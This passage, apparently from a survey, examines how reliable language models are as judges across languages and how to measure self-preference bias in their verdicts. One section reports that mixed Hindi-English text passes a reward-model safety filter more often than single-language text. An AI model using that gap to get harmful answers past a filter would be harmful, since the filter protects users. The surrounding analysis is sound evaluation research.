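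The test compares ratings item by item, whereas Almaghout and colleagues calculated one alpha for a whole test set. They report Calderon and colleagues' finding that the outcome depends heavily on the task and on what the annotators are rating. A model might pass when it rates fluency but fail when it rates accuracy. The test also becomes unreliable when the human raters agree poorly. If Ana's ratings hardly match Ben's and Chidi's, almost any model can match them as well as she does. Almaghout and colleagues give this unreliability as a reason not to treat their models as substitutes for people, even in the languages where the models agreed better.

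### Languages that researchers didn't check

Many researchers skip these comparisons in the languages where they most need them. The survey covered 33 papers that used a model as an evaluator in multilingual work or in languages with little training text. In 23, researchers compared the judge with human ratings or other trusted labels in at least one language they used it for. In two others, they checked only whether the judge was consistent, and in the remaining eight they didn't check it at all.

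The 23 include papers that checked the judge in only some of their languages. For example, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge of dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. English ratings were already available, but a judge is least likely to need checking in English.

Three of the eight papers without any check covered languages with little training text. In one, the researchers used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali and cited earlier work on the model's multilingual abilities. In another, three models scored answers in Yoruba, and no one checked the scores. In the third, the researchers treated a judge's preferences in 18 languages, including Telugu and Swahili, as the correct answers.

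Developers can't assume that results from one language will hold in another. The survey cites a 2024 study by Hada and colleagues in which GPT-4 tended to give high scores when human raters disagreed with each other, especially in lower-resource languages and those with non-Latin scripts. It also notes that the judge in Watts and colleagues' study agreed with people less on answers that depended on local culture. Developers may therefore need to check a judge on different types of question as well as in different languages. Fu and Liu reported a kappa of about 0.3 across 25 languages, but this measures a judge's agreement with itself, so it can't replace a comparison with human raters.

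### Correcting the judge's average

A developer who finds that a judge is too generous doesn't necessarily have to discard it. Suppose a judge gives 2,000 chatbot answers an average of 82. The developer picks another 200 answers at random from the same source and has both people and the judge score them. People give these an average of 74, and the judge gives them 81. The judge is 7 points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for the system is

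82 + (74 − 81) = 75.

The 200 human scores alone would give 74. The correction adds a point because the judge scored the 2,000 answers slightly higher than the 200, which suggests that those 200 were slightly worse than average.

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply a more general version of this correction to translation. They call it prediction-powered evaluation. The formula is

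corrected average = λ × judge's average on unlabelled texts + people's average on labelled texts − λ × judge's average on labelled texts.

λ (lambda) sets how much influence the judge has. Setting λ = 1 gives the calculation above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human scores. The corrected estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, meaning that it's right on average over many random samples. The labelled and unlabelled texts come from the same source, so the judge's expected average is the same on both. The judge's two terms therefore cancel on average, leaving the expected human score.

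The best λ gives the least uncertain estimate:

λ = covariance of human and judge scores / [(1 + labelled texts / unlabelled texts) × variance of judge scores].

If the judge's scores are unrelated to people's, λ is 0 and the developer loses only the cost of running the judge. If the judge uses a scale from 0 to 1 and people use one from 0 to 100, λ also converts between the two scales. Even a judge that consistently preferred bad translations would help, because λ would be negative.

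To compare two systems, Gao and colleagues replace each score in the formula with the difference between the two systems' scores on the same source text. When there are far more unlabelled than labelled texts, the share of human ratings saved is roughly

r²,

where r is the correlation between the human and judge score differences. A correlation of 0.6 saves about 36% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. A judge that ranks systems well but scores single texts badly may therefore save very little. When Gao and colleagues ranked metrics by this saving, the order was closer to rankings based on single segments than to the usual rankings based on whole systems.

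They tested the method on six sets of WMT translations from 2022 to 2024, with 20 to 200 labelled texts and 800 unlabelled ones in each trial. They calculated 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true difference between two systems 95% of the time. With GEMBA's scores alone, the intervals were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. With the correction, they contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human ratings alone. BLEU also narrowed the intervals, but much less than the trained metric MetricX did.

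In simulations with few labelled texts, the standard test for a difference between systems gave too many false positives, so Gao and colleagues suggest a permutation test instead. Their WMT data didn't include any language with as little training text as Yoruba. The correction should still be unbiased for Yoruba, but if the judge reads the language badly, r will be low and most of the saving will disappear. The labelled sample also has to be in Yoruba, because a judge that scores English texts 7 points too high could score texts in another language 20 points too high.

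The correction can only estimate what the human raters would have said, so any mistake they share will remain in the result. It also corrects only the average, so a developer who knows that the true average is 75 still doesn't know which of the 2,000 answers are bad.

### Choosing which texts a person should check

The Pali–English study described earlier used a judge to find the bad translations. Three models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3, translated 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored a sample of 3,000 translations without seeing a reference translation.

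*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* reports that the lowest-scoring 10% contained 169 of the 207 major errors, or 81.6%. But the three models that gave the scores also decided what counted as a major error, this time with a published English translation to help them, so some of this success may come from the models agreeing with themselves.

The study's author, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the translations as an independent check. In this set, the lowest-scoring 10% contained 47.3% of the major errors he found. The drop is less serious than it looks because he deliberately included many difficult cases, and 91 of the 500 translations had major errors. The lowest-scoring 10% was only 50 translations, so even a perfect judge could have put at most 55% of the 91 there. Of those 50 translations, 43 had major errors.

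A fairer comparison is how often a randomly chosen translation with a major error gets a worse score than a randomly chosen one without. This was 97.0% when models labeled the major errors and 92.4% when the author did. When the study replaced the judges with models about as strong as the translators, none of which scored its own work, the figures fell to 88.5% and 78.9%. A scholar who translates with the best available model may not have a stronger one to check the translation.

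The three models and the author gave the same label (valid, minor error or major error) to 72.4% of the 500 translations. Chance would have produced about 37% agreement, so kappa was 0.559. The models missed few of the errors the author found, but they marked errors in many translations that he considered valid. When the labels are used to decide what to check, false alarms are better than missed errors, because a false alarm only takes some of the reader's time, while a missed error may reach print. The author was the only human rater, so there is no way to tell how often a second Pali scholar would have agreed with him.

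The labelled sample used to correct a judge's average score needs to be random. The translations flagged for checking can't serve as this sample because they are the ones the judge scored lowest, and its errors on them may differ from its errors on the rest. Someone with time to check 200 translations could check mostly the lowest-scoring ones, but would need to choose some at random to estimate how much the judge overscores on average.

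## Testing whether the verdict changes with the language

Before collecting human ratings in a new language, a developer can measure the judge's flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change when only the language changes.

### Changing only the language

In the earlier example of the request for exactly three tips on sleeping better, the developer

1. translates the request and both answers into Chinese without correcting any faults;
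2. has the judge compare the answers in English twice, once with each answer first;
3. repeats both comparisons in Chinese;
4. compares the English and Chinese verdicts for each order to find the flip rate.

A developer who changed the order and the language together couldn't tell which had changed the verdict. The two English comparisons differ only in order, so they also provide a baseline. Rerunning the same English prompt, or rewording it, would provide two more. If rewording the English changes 10% of the verdicts and switching to Chinese changes 12%, there is little evidence that Chinese itself affects the verdict.

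When a judge's verdict changes with the language, the change alone doesn't show which verdict was wrong. If the developer knows which answer is better, they can separate the changes into errors the judge makes only in the second language and errors it makes only in the first.

### English, Chinese and mixed text

Yin calls this test Judge-LS. Its 419 items come from the LLMBar benchmark, and 319 are adversarial pairs, meant to be hard for a judge. GPT-4.1 Mini translated each item into Chinese and into a natural mix of Chinese and English. Four judges then compared the answers in all three versions, with the answers in both orders. They also compared each good English answer with its Chinese translation, which brought the total to 13,408 verdicts.

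The table gives the results in percent. Accuracy counts a tie as half right. The last three columns show how often the verdict changed.

| Judge | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Chinese | Accuracy, mixed | English to Chinese | English to mixed | Order swapped, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 78.8 | 72.8 | 73.0 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 15.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.9 | 74.3 | 74.4 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 13.6 |
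| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.8 | 83.7 | 82.9 | 11.1 | 12.2 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.5 | 87.8 | 88.9 | 11.1 | 10.7 | 9.3 |

All four judges were most accurate in English. When the language changed, 10.7–14.4% of verdicts flipped, but swapping the order of the answers in English flipped nearly as many, and for GPT-4.1 Mini slightly more. Many of the language flips may therefore be close calls that any small change would reverse. Yin doesn't report how often verdicts changed when a judge reread the same English prompt or read a reworded one, so it's unclear how many of the flips come from the language itself.

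For both GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek, more verdicts changed from right to wrong in Chinese than from wrong to right. If the flips were only noise, the two numbers would be about equal. With ties counted as wrong, GPT-4.1 Mini's accuracy was 6.2 points lower in Chinese, and 14.1% of its verdicts changed between right and wrong. So about 10% of its verdicts went from right to wrong, and about 4% went from wrong to right. For DeepSeek, the figures were about 7% and 4%.

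Yin found this imbalance statistically significant for every judge, in both Chinese and mixed text. The test somewhat overstates the certainty because it treats the two orders of each item as separate evidence. DeepSeek's result in Chinese (p = 0.0105) might not be significant under a stricter test. Still, accuracy fell for all four judges. The best estimate is that switching to Chinese lowers accuracy by three to six points, which is much less than the flip rate.

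Language also affected how much the order of the answers mattered. On average, swapping them changed 12.1% of verdicts in English, 14.9% in Chinese and 18.1% in mixed text. Gemini's figure more than doubled, from 10.3% in English to 22.2% in mixed text. Having a judge compare answers in only one order to save money is therefore riskier with mixed text than with English.

### Faults in the test set

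The drop in accuracy could also come from translation errors that changed which answer was right. All four judges read the same translations, so such errors could lower every judge's score in Chinese.

Yin checked the translations with a program that looked for empty fields, much shorter text and changed numbers. It flagged 19 items, and without them the flip rates were still between 9.1% and 13.8%. But the program couldn't check meaning, and no bilingual reader reviewed the whole set. GPT-4.1 Mini was both the translator and one of the judges, so it may have misread some instructions the same way in both roles. Translating the items gave it no obvious advantage as a judge, since its accuracy fell more in Chinese than any other judge's.

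A few bad translations can badly distort a study's results, as research on hedging shows. *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker* (Datta and Baitalik, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o mini marks down correct answers that begin with hedges such as "I think" or "probably". In a pilot with five questions in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English), the model accepted 19 of 20 correct answers when they were worded directly, but only 12 of 20 when they were hedged. This looked like a strong bias against admitting uncertainty.

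When Datta and Baitalik read the errors, they found that some of the hedged templates were unnatural or ambiguous, especially in Hindi. They rewrote the templates and expanded the test to 320 questions, and the original finding disappeared. GPT-4o mini accepted 99.84% of the correct direct answers and 99.92% of the correct hedged ones. The rewriting might not explain the whole change, because the new questions may also have been easier.

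GPT-4o mini did, however, prefer direct answers to hedged ones. When both were correct, it chose the direct answer in 1,276 of 1,280 comparisons and called the other four ties. It chose a wrong direct answer over a correct hedged one in only two of 1,280 comparisons. Testing one answer at a time would not have revealed this preference.

Even the larger test had faults, such as labeling "Luna" a wrong name for the Moon. That label accounted for seven of the ten remaining errors when GPT-4o mini judged one answer at a time. Before blaming a judge for a difference between languages, a developer should have a speaker of each language read the items where the verdicts differ.

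### Consistency across 25 languages

Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five models in 25 languages. The models judged answers to reading questions, maths solutions, translations, summaries and lines of dialogue, either marking them correct or incorrect or grading them from 1 to 5. Fu and Liu treated a model's verdicts in each language as a separate rater's and calculated Fleiss' kappa. The values they list average about 0.24 for the yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for the grades, lower than the overall figure of about 0.3 given earlier.

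These numbers are easy to misread. Fu and Liu gave the judges only correct answers, because parallel wrong answers are hard to obtain. On the reading questions, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.67% of the answers, yet its kappa was only 0.14. With so many acceptances, two verdicts would match 95.4% of the time by chance:

0.9767² + 0.0233² = 0.954.

GPT-3.5's kappa of 0.14 then means that its verdicts in two languages matched about 96.1% of the time. GPT-4o's kappa on summaries was much higher, at 0.54, but it accepted only 65.57% of them, and its verdicts matched about 79% of the time. GPT-3.5 therefore changed its verdict far less often, despite its lower kappa. Kappa is still useful for showing that GPT-3.5's few rejections fell on different answers in different languages, but it's a poor guide to how often a user would see a verdict change.

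A test that uses only correct answers also can't show whether a judge recognizes wrong ones, because a judge that accepted everything would have perfect accuracy.

Verdicts were generally more consistent with the English ones in European languages and less consistent in languages with less training text. On maths problems, one model's Telugu verdicts agreed with its English ones barely more than chance would predict. Asking for a short explanation raised GPT-4o's kappa on the reading questions from 0.25 to 0.32, but with a more detailed rubric it rose only from 0.21 to 0.22.

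Larger models weren't reliably more consistent. On translations, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters was more consistent than Qwen2.5 with 72 billion. The evidence on multilingual training is weaker, because it comes from comparing Aya Expanse with models that also differ from it in size and other training. Aya was about as consistent as Qwen2.5 72B on yes-or-no verdicts and did worse on maths. So multilingual training doesn't guarantee consistency, but Aya might have been even less consistent without it.

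Newer judges can be much more consistent across languages. Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, had 22 models choose the better of two answers about an image in 25 languages. On one of their two test sets, GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 80.6% and 82.5%, even in Bengali and Kazakh, but Claude Haiku 4.5's ranged from 51.9% in Kazakh to 58.7% in Greek. They also found that a model's size and architecture were poor predictors of how well it judged in different languages.

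Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the verdicts are the same. A judge that is right 81% of the time in both English and Kazakh could be wrong about different items in each, and up to 38% of its verdicts could differ between the two languages. This is why *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) separates new errors from corrected ones. For low-resource languages, it reports that 10.5% of judgements went from correct in English to incorrect, while 1.4% went the other way. Jev, the model it tests, was more consistent with its own English verdicts than Qwen was, but less consistent than GPT-6.1, and the gap to GPT-6.1 was wider in low-resource languages.

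### Do judges prefer English answers?

Two studies appear to disagree about whether judges favour English when they compare an English answer with one in another language. *Fairness or Fluency?* found that most judges favoured the English answer, at least when the question was in English. Yin found no such preference.

*Fairness or Fluency?* used multiple-choice exam questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages. Each comparison paired the right option with a wrong one. One was in English and the other in the second language, and the judge had to choose between them without the option of a tie. The study calculated

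English preference = accuracy when the right answer is in English − accuracy when the right answer is in the other language.

Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the right answer is in English and 70% of the time when it's in Swahili. The 20-point difference is its English preference. The judge chooses the English answer in 90% of the first set of cases and 30% of the second, so if the sets are equally large, it chooses English 60% of the time overall.

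Yin instead compared a good English answer with its own Chinese translation and allowed ties. DeepSeek called 97.5% of these comparisons ties, GPT-4.1 Mini 95.6%, Gemini 92.6% and Claude Haiku 82.3%. When the judges chose a winner, they all chose the Chinese version more often. Claude Haiku chose the Chinese version in 15.0% of comparisons and the English version in 2.6%.

Allowing ties can hide a weak preference, but it doesn't explain why Chinese won most of the remaining comparisons. GPT-4.1 Mini may have made the answers slightly smoother or more specific when it translated them into Chinese, which might explain the preference. Claude Haiku preferred Chinese much more strongly than GPT-4.1 Mini did, which is not what we would expect if judges were simply favouring their own writing.

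The choice of languages probably matters too, because judges read Chinese far better than Yoruba. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, two of the models did little better than chance with Yoruba and Swahili even when both answers were in the same language. A judge that can't read the Yoruba option has to decide from the English one alone. If it is better at recognizing a right answer than at rejecting a plausible wrong one, it will choose English too often even if it has no bias toward English itself. Yin's comparison can't detect this effect because both answers are right.

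The two studies also had no judge in common. To settle the question, someone would have to give the same judges both kinds of comparison in the same languages, with and without ties. Until then, Yin's result is no reason to assume a judge will be fair to a Swahili answer. A developer can check by putting the right answer in English half the time and in Swahili half the time.

When both answers were in the same language, the judges in *Fairness or Fluency?* did best in European languages, then Asian ones, and worst in Swahili and Yoruba. The gaps were smallest in maths and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. Some of these gaps may come from a lack of knowledge rather than a fault in judging, since the judge has to know the answer to an exam question to pick the right option.

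The study also reports that the language of the answers usually mattered more than the language of the question. This result needs checking for answers in the same language, because the printed formulas don't match the study's definitions. The study defines the effect of the question as the accuracy lost by translating only the question, but the formula subtracts the accuracy with only the answers translated. The formula for the effect of the answers instead subtracts the accuracy with only the question translated. If the calculations followed these formulas, the conclusion for answers in the same language would be reversed. The formulas for answers in different languages match their definitions.

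A possible cause of the English preference is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text's tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. Models predict English better than Yoruba, and judges may favour text they predict well, which is also one proposed explanation for self-preference. In comparisons between English and Chinese, M-Prometheus tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, but the correlation was only −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in its preferences.

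*Fairness or Fluency?* then used regression to test whether language helped predict the preference after controlling for perplexity. It did, especially for languages such as Yoruba. But the perplexity figures are noisy, partly because GPT-4.1 first had to rewrite the options in each model's usual style. A better measure of perplexity might reduce the effect attributed to language itself.

### Do lower-resource languages get higher scores?

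Studies also disagree about judges that score one answer at a time. *Fairness or Fluency?* cites several earlier studies, including Fu and Liu's, as evidence that judges give lower scores in languages with less training text. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) found the opposite.

Zhou and colleagues tested four prompted judges and four reward models in 23 languages. A reward model is trained to score answers by quality, and developers mainly use it to train other models. The prompted judges gave the same answers an average of 3.71 out of 5 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models tended to give higher scores in languages with a smaller share of the web, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between a language's average score and its share.

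Both findings could be true, because the studies used different kinds of answer. Fu and Liu had the judges score correct answers, while Zhou and colleagues analysed the scores of the worse answer in each pair. A judge that reads a language badly may be poor at telling good answers from bad ones and give both a middling score, which would be too low for the good answers and too high for the bad ones.

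Some of Zhou and colleagues' results fit this explanation. After they removed the differences in average score, the reward models' scores varied most in English, with a standard deviation of 5.92, and least in Persian, at 4.69. But the explanation can't account for Aya's scores for the worse answers to ordinary chat questions, which averaged 4.42 in English and 4.64 in Hindi. Scores that close to the top of the scale should have fallen in Hindi if the judge were moving towards the middle.

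The language of the instructions may also have contributed. Fu and Liu wrote their prompt in English, while Zhou and colleagues translated theirs into each language. Mehrabi and colleagues' results, described earlier, show that translated instructions can raise one model's scores and lower another's. This wouldn't explain the reward models' results, however, because those models had no instructions.

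"Lower-resource" means different things in these studies. Zhou and colleagues classify all 23 of their languages as high- or mid-resource. The list includes Hindi, Hebrew and Greek, but no language with as little training text as Yoruba. Scores might rise in languages with somewhat less training text and fall in languages the judge can barely process. Testing this would require scoring good and bad answers with the same prompt in languages ranging from English to Yoruba.

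Zhou and colleagues suspect that judges give higher scores when they are uncertain. They measured uncertainty by adding up the surprisal of each token in an answer, which is higher when a model gives the token a lower probability. Languages with higher total surprisal tended to get higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.81 when averaged over the reward models and 0.35 to 0.67 within single models. For two prompted judges, they instead had each judge assess an answer five times and measured how much the judgements differed in meaning. Languages in which the judgements varied more also tended to get higher scores.

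But uncertainty doesn't explain the whole pattern, because language still helped predict the score after Zhou and colleagues controlled for total surprise. Within a single language, several of the reward models gave lower scores to the more surprising chat answers, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Total surprise also increases with answer length, so comparisons within a language mix the effects of uncertainty and length.

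These results can be consistent with the finding that judges prefer less surprising answers, because the two studies measured different things. Perplexity is an average per token, and Zhou and colleagues found that this average was nearly the same in every language, because models split text in unfamiliar languages into more tokens. A judge could be lenient towards Hindi in general and still prefer the more familiar of two answers when comparing them directly.

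### One threshold for several languages

A difference in scores between languages can go unnoticed because developers often test judges on pairs. Suppose a judge gives every Hindi answer three points more than the same answer in English:

| Question | Better answer, English | Worse answer, English | Better answer, Hindi | Worse answer, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 9 | 5 |
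| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 7 |

The judge ranks all four pairs correctly in both languages, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. But a filter that accepts every answer with a score of 5 or more will accept none of the worse answers in English and three of the four in Hindi. The three extra points cancel when the judge compares two Hindi answers, but they can raise a worse Hindi answer above the filter's fixed threshold.

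Zhou and colleagues set a threshold for each reward model at its median score across all languages and calculated the share of worse answers that passed. On a set of difficult chat questions, the gap between the languages with the highest and lowest pass rates reached 43 points. Their summary cites this figure alongside pairwise accuracy above 90%, which is a little misleading. Only one of the eight judges and reward models averaged more than 90% on the ordinary chat and safety questions for which they report accuracy by language. Among results with accuracy above 95%, the largest gap was 34 points, which still supports their argument.

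With the reward model Skywork-LLaMA-8B, the worse answers to safety questions passed 23% of the time in English and 67% in Ukrainian. One question asked why free speech leads to hate speech. The better answer challenged the premise and the worse one accepted it. Skywork ranked the two correctly in both languages, but the worse answer scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored 3.57 and passed.

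If a company used such scores as a safety filter, people could get harmful answers past it more easily in some languages than in others. The results don't show how often this would happen. Some of the safety questions only look dangerous, so the worse answer may be an unnecessary refusal. A real filter also probably wouldn't use the median as its threshold.

A stricter threshold would shrink the percentage-point gap between the two languages' pass rates, but it could make the ratio between them worse. Suppose scores in the two languages follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages of −0.5 and 0.5. With a threshold of 0, 31% of answers pass in the first language and 69% in the second. With a threshold of 2, only 0.6% and 6.7% pass. The gap falls from 38 points to 6, but an answer in the second language becomes about eleven times as likely to pass as one in the first, up from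 about twice as likely. A developer should therefore measure the gap at the threshold the filter will use.

The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each language. This is equivalent to subtracting each language's average advantage from its scores:

corrected score = score − (average score in that language − average score in all languages).

In the example, the correction would remove the three-point difference and make the filter treat both languages alike. In Zhou and colleagues' data, it cut the average gap from 33.4 points to 11.6. They tested the correction on the same answers they used to calculate it, so it may work less well on new ones. It also can't fix a difference in how widely the scores spread, or a judge that scores some Hindi answers too high but not others. The developer needs comparable texts in every language to calculate the correction, since otherwise it would also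 remove real differences in quality.

A filter with a separate threshold for each language must first identify the language, and mixed text can cause errors. Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content from the safety questions inside an English wrapper, and a standard language detector labelled 44% of these texts as English. Skywork gives English lower scores overall, so its English threshold was −22.06, against −13.45 for Hindi. Half of the answers in each language passed that language's threshold, but 75% of the mixed texts passed the English one.

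The wrapper may also have changed the scores, so the wrong threshold might not explain all of the increase. An attacker would benefit either way. A developer could apply the higher threshold to any text that contains both languages, though this would block more acceptable text from people who normally mix them. It would also require a detector that recognizes mixed text, and the one in this test often failed to do so.

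### Judging in several languages

Yin suggests checking a verdict against other language versions of the same item, or having a second judge decide when the language seems to matter, but didn't test either method. For instance, a developer could have a judge read an item in English and in Chinese and accept the verdict if it is the same in both.

In Yin's figures for GPT-4.1 Mini, with ties counted as wrong, the model was right in both languages about 68% of the time, only in English 10%, only in Chinese 4%, and in neither 18%. A second judge that always picked the right side when the two verdicts differed would raise accuracy to about 82%, compared with 78% for English alone. If it chose at random, accuracy would fall to about 75%.

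Agreement between languages is also weaker evidence than it seems. When GPT-4.1 Mini was either right in both languages or wrong in both, it was right about 79% of the time, hardly better than in English alone. It made most of its errors in both languages, so comparing languages can't reveal them.

Fu and Liu took a majority vote of Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. The vote was usually more consistent across languages than the least consistent of the three models, but it beat the most consistent one in only two of ten comparisons, both with yes-or-no verdicts. Voting therefore mainly helps a developer who doesn't know which model is most consistent. A developer who has already tested the three models in the relevant languages would usually get more consistent verdicts by using the best one alone, with about a third as many calls.

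## Measuring whether a model favours its own output

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival model's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. Some of those wins may be deserved, so a developer needs an independent verdict on every pair, whether from people, from other models or from a program that checks the answers. With such verdicts, the 70 wins might divide like this:

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the rival's answer | Total |
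|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| The rival's answer is better | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge deserved 54 of its 70 wins but not the other 16. It also missed six wins it deserved, so its total is only 10 above the correct figure of 60. Researchers have based different measures of self-preference on the 70 total wins, the net excess of 10 and the 16 undeserved wins, which makes their results hard to compare.

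### Comparing the judge with an independent verdict

The simplest measure needs no independent verdict:

raw difference = judge's average score for its own answers − its average score for other models' answers.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng used differences of this kind in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), a paper that much of the later work aims to test or correct. The measure assumes that all the models write equally well.

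Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract the wins that the judge deserves:

DBG score = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold judges' win rate for the same answers.

DBG stands for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge, whose verdict the researchers treat as correct. In the table, the DBG score is 70 − 60 = 10 points. Subtracting the gold judge's score can change the conclusion. Qwen2.5 72B gave itself 52.3% of the wins against Llama 3.1 70B, while Llama gave Qwen only 50.0%, which looks like self-preference. But the gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so its DBG score was −2.2 points.

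The gold verdicts came from three other models: GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. On 100 questions that people also judged, they matched the human verdicts 74% of the time. The method assumes that the gold judges' errors are small or cancel out. If all three favoured the judge's style, their verdicts would treat that style as quality and hide the bias. The DBG score is also a net figure, so a judge that wrongly gave its own output ten wins and wrongly denied it ten others would score zero.

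Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, keep the two kinds of win apart. They call a deserved win legitimate self-preference and an undeserved one illegitimate self-preference. Each has its own rate:

legitimate rate = deserved wins / cases where the judge's answer is better = 54 / 60 = 90%

illegitimate rate = undeserved wins / cases where the rival's answer is better = 16 / 40 = 40%.

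The researchers applied this split to news summaries by Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5, with Llama as the judge. The gold verdicts also came from models (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but the researchers checked 283 of the decisions by hand.

### Using human ratings

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, rely on people for the independent verdict. Nine models wrote 5,364 answers and summaries. Three trained raters scored each text for qualities such as completeness and helpfulness, and the nine models scored them too. Spiliopoulou and colleagues then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

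judge's score = judge's baseline + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family.

"Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the text and 0 if it didn't. "Family" is 1 if the text came from a related model, such as an older Claude when the judge is a newer one. β measures how closely the judge follows human scores, γ measures self-preference, and λ measures favour towards the judge's family. In one of the paper's illustrations, the baseline is 0, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people rate a text at 0.5, the judge gives it 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 when an unrelated model wrote it, and 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 when the judge wrote it. Each judge has its own baseline, so a judge that scores every model generously doesn't appear to favour itself.

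GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own texts. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own texts too low. The effects were small, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so the differences between models were small too. A difference of 0.02 between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be about as large as the bias.

The human ratings are the weak point, with a Krippendorff's alpha that averaged only 0.28, although all three raters agreed 81% of the time. When the human scores are noisy, the regression doesn't fully correct for quality, and part of a strong model's real advantage ends up in γ. This error would make the best models appear to favour their own output and the weakest appear to underrate their own output, which is close to what Spiliopoulou and colleagues found. But it doesn't explain the result for GPT-3.5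 Turbo, which was not among the best models. The main results also held when they replaced the human scores with scores from unrelated models, and when they removed texts by the two weakest models.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, avoid the need for human scores by using only pairs of roughly equal answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of 10, and two answers count as equal if their averages differ by no more than 0.25. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order swapped, and its choice counts only if it picks the same answer both times. Then

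self-preference = rate of choosing its own answer − rate of choosing a given answer when it wrote neither.

Of the 20 models Yang and colleagues tested, eight significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three did neither. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its self-preference was 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, so its self-preference was −22.9 points. Seven models failed a test of basic judging ability, which required them to pick the clearly better of two very unequal answers at least 80% of the time, so their self-preference scores mean little.

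As Yang and colleagues define it, the baseline can't also remove a judge's general preferences in style, though they argue that it does. It covers every pair of other models' answers from both sides, so each consistent choice counts once as a win and once as a loss. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs on which the judge chose consistently, whatever its preferences. A judge that prefers bullet points and writes in them would still seem to favour itself.

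The method also depends on GPT-5's and Gemini's judgments of which answers are equal in quality. Yang and colleagues had three experts group 1,000 answers, mostly close cases, by quality. The experts' groups matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. All the questions came from a set of 100 mainly English prompts, so the results may not carry over to other languages.

### How much of it is ordinary bad judging

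On all these measures, a model can seem to favour its own output when it is only guessing. If it answers a question badly, the question is probably hard for it, and it will also have trouble judging other answers to that question. It may then pick its own bad answer by chance, and not because it wrote it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, add a control for this. They

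1. take a question on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's;
2. measure the probability that the judge picks its own answer over the rival's;
3. find another model whose answer was also worse than the rival's;
4. measure the probability that the judge picks that answer over the rival's;
5. subtract the second probability from the first and average the result over many questions.

If a judge picked its own worse answers 40% of the time and another model's worse answers 35% of the time, only the 5-point difference would count as self-preference, and the other 35 points would be ordinary error.

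Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies, including Panickssery's and Chen's, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, ordinary error accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured. Half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, and some reductions exceeded 100% because the judge favoured the other model's bad answers over its own. Leaving out the news summaries, the judges picked their own worse answers about 39% of the time on average, and about 5 percentage points of this remained after the control. The judges differed widely, and the table gives some examples in percent and percentage points.

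| Judge | Task | Picked its own worse answer | Excess over the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths | 30.6 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Maths | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Multiple-choice exams | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Chat | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Chat | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The chat results suggest that guessing can also produce a high DBG score, which changes the meaning of one of Chen and colleagues' main findings. They used the score to conclude that larger models favour themselves less, partly because Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B and the 14B version scored only 2.1. But the smallest Qwen picked the worse answer half the time, whether the answer was its own or another model's, which looks like guessing. A judge that guesses gives itself 50% of the wins, so if it deserves only 8%, its DBG score is 42 points even though it has no preference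 for its own work. The 32B version made far fewer errors, but about half of them disappeared when another model had written the worse answer. A developer would still get fewer undeserved wins from the larger model.

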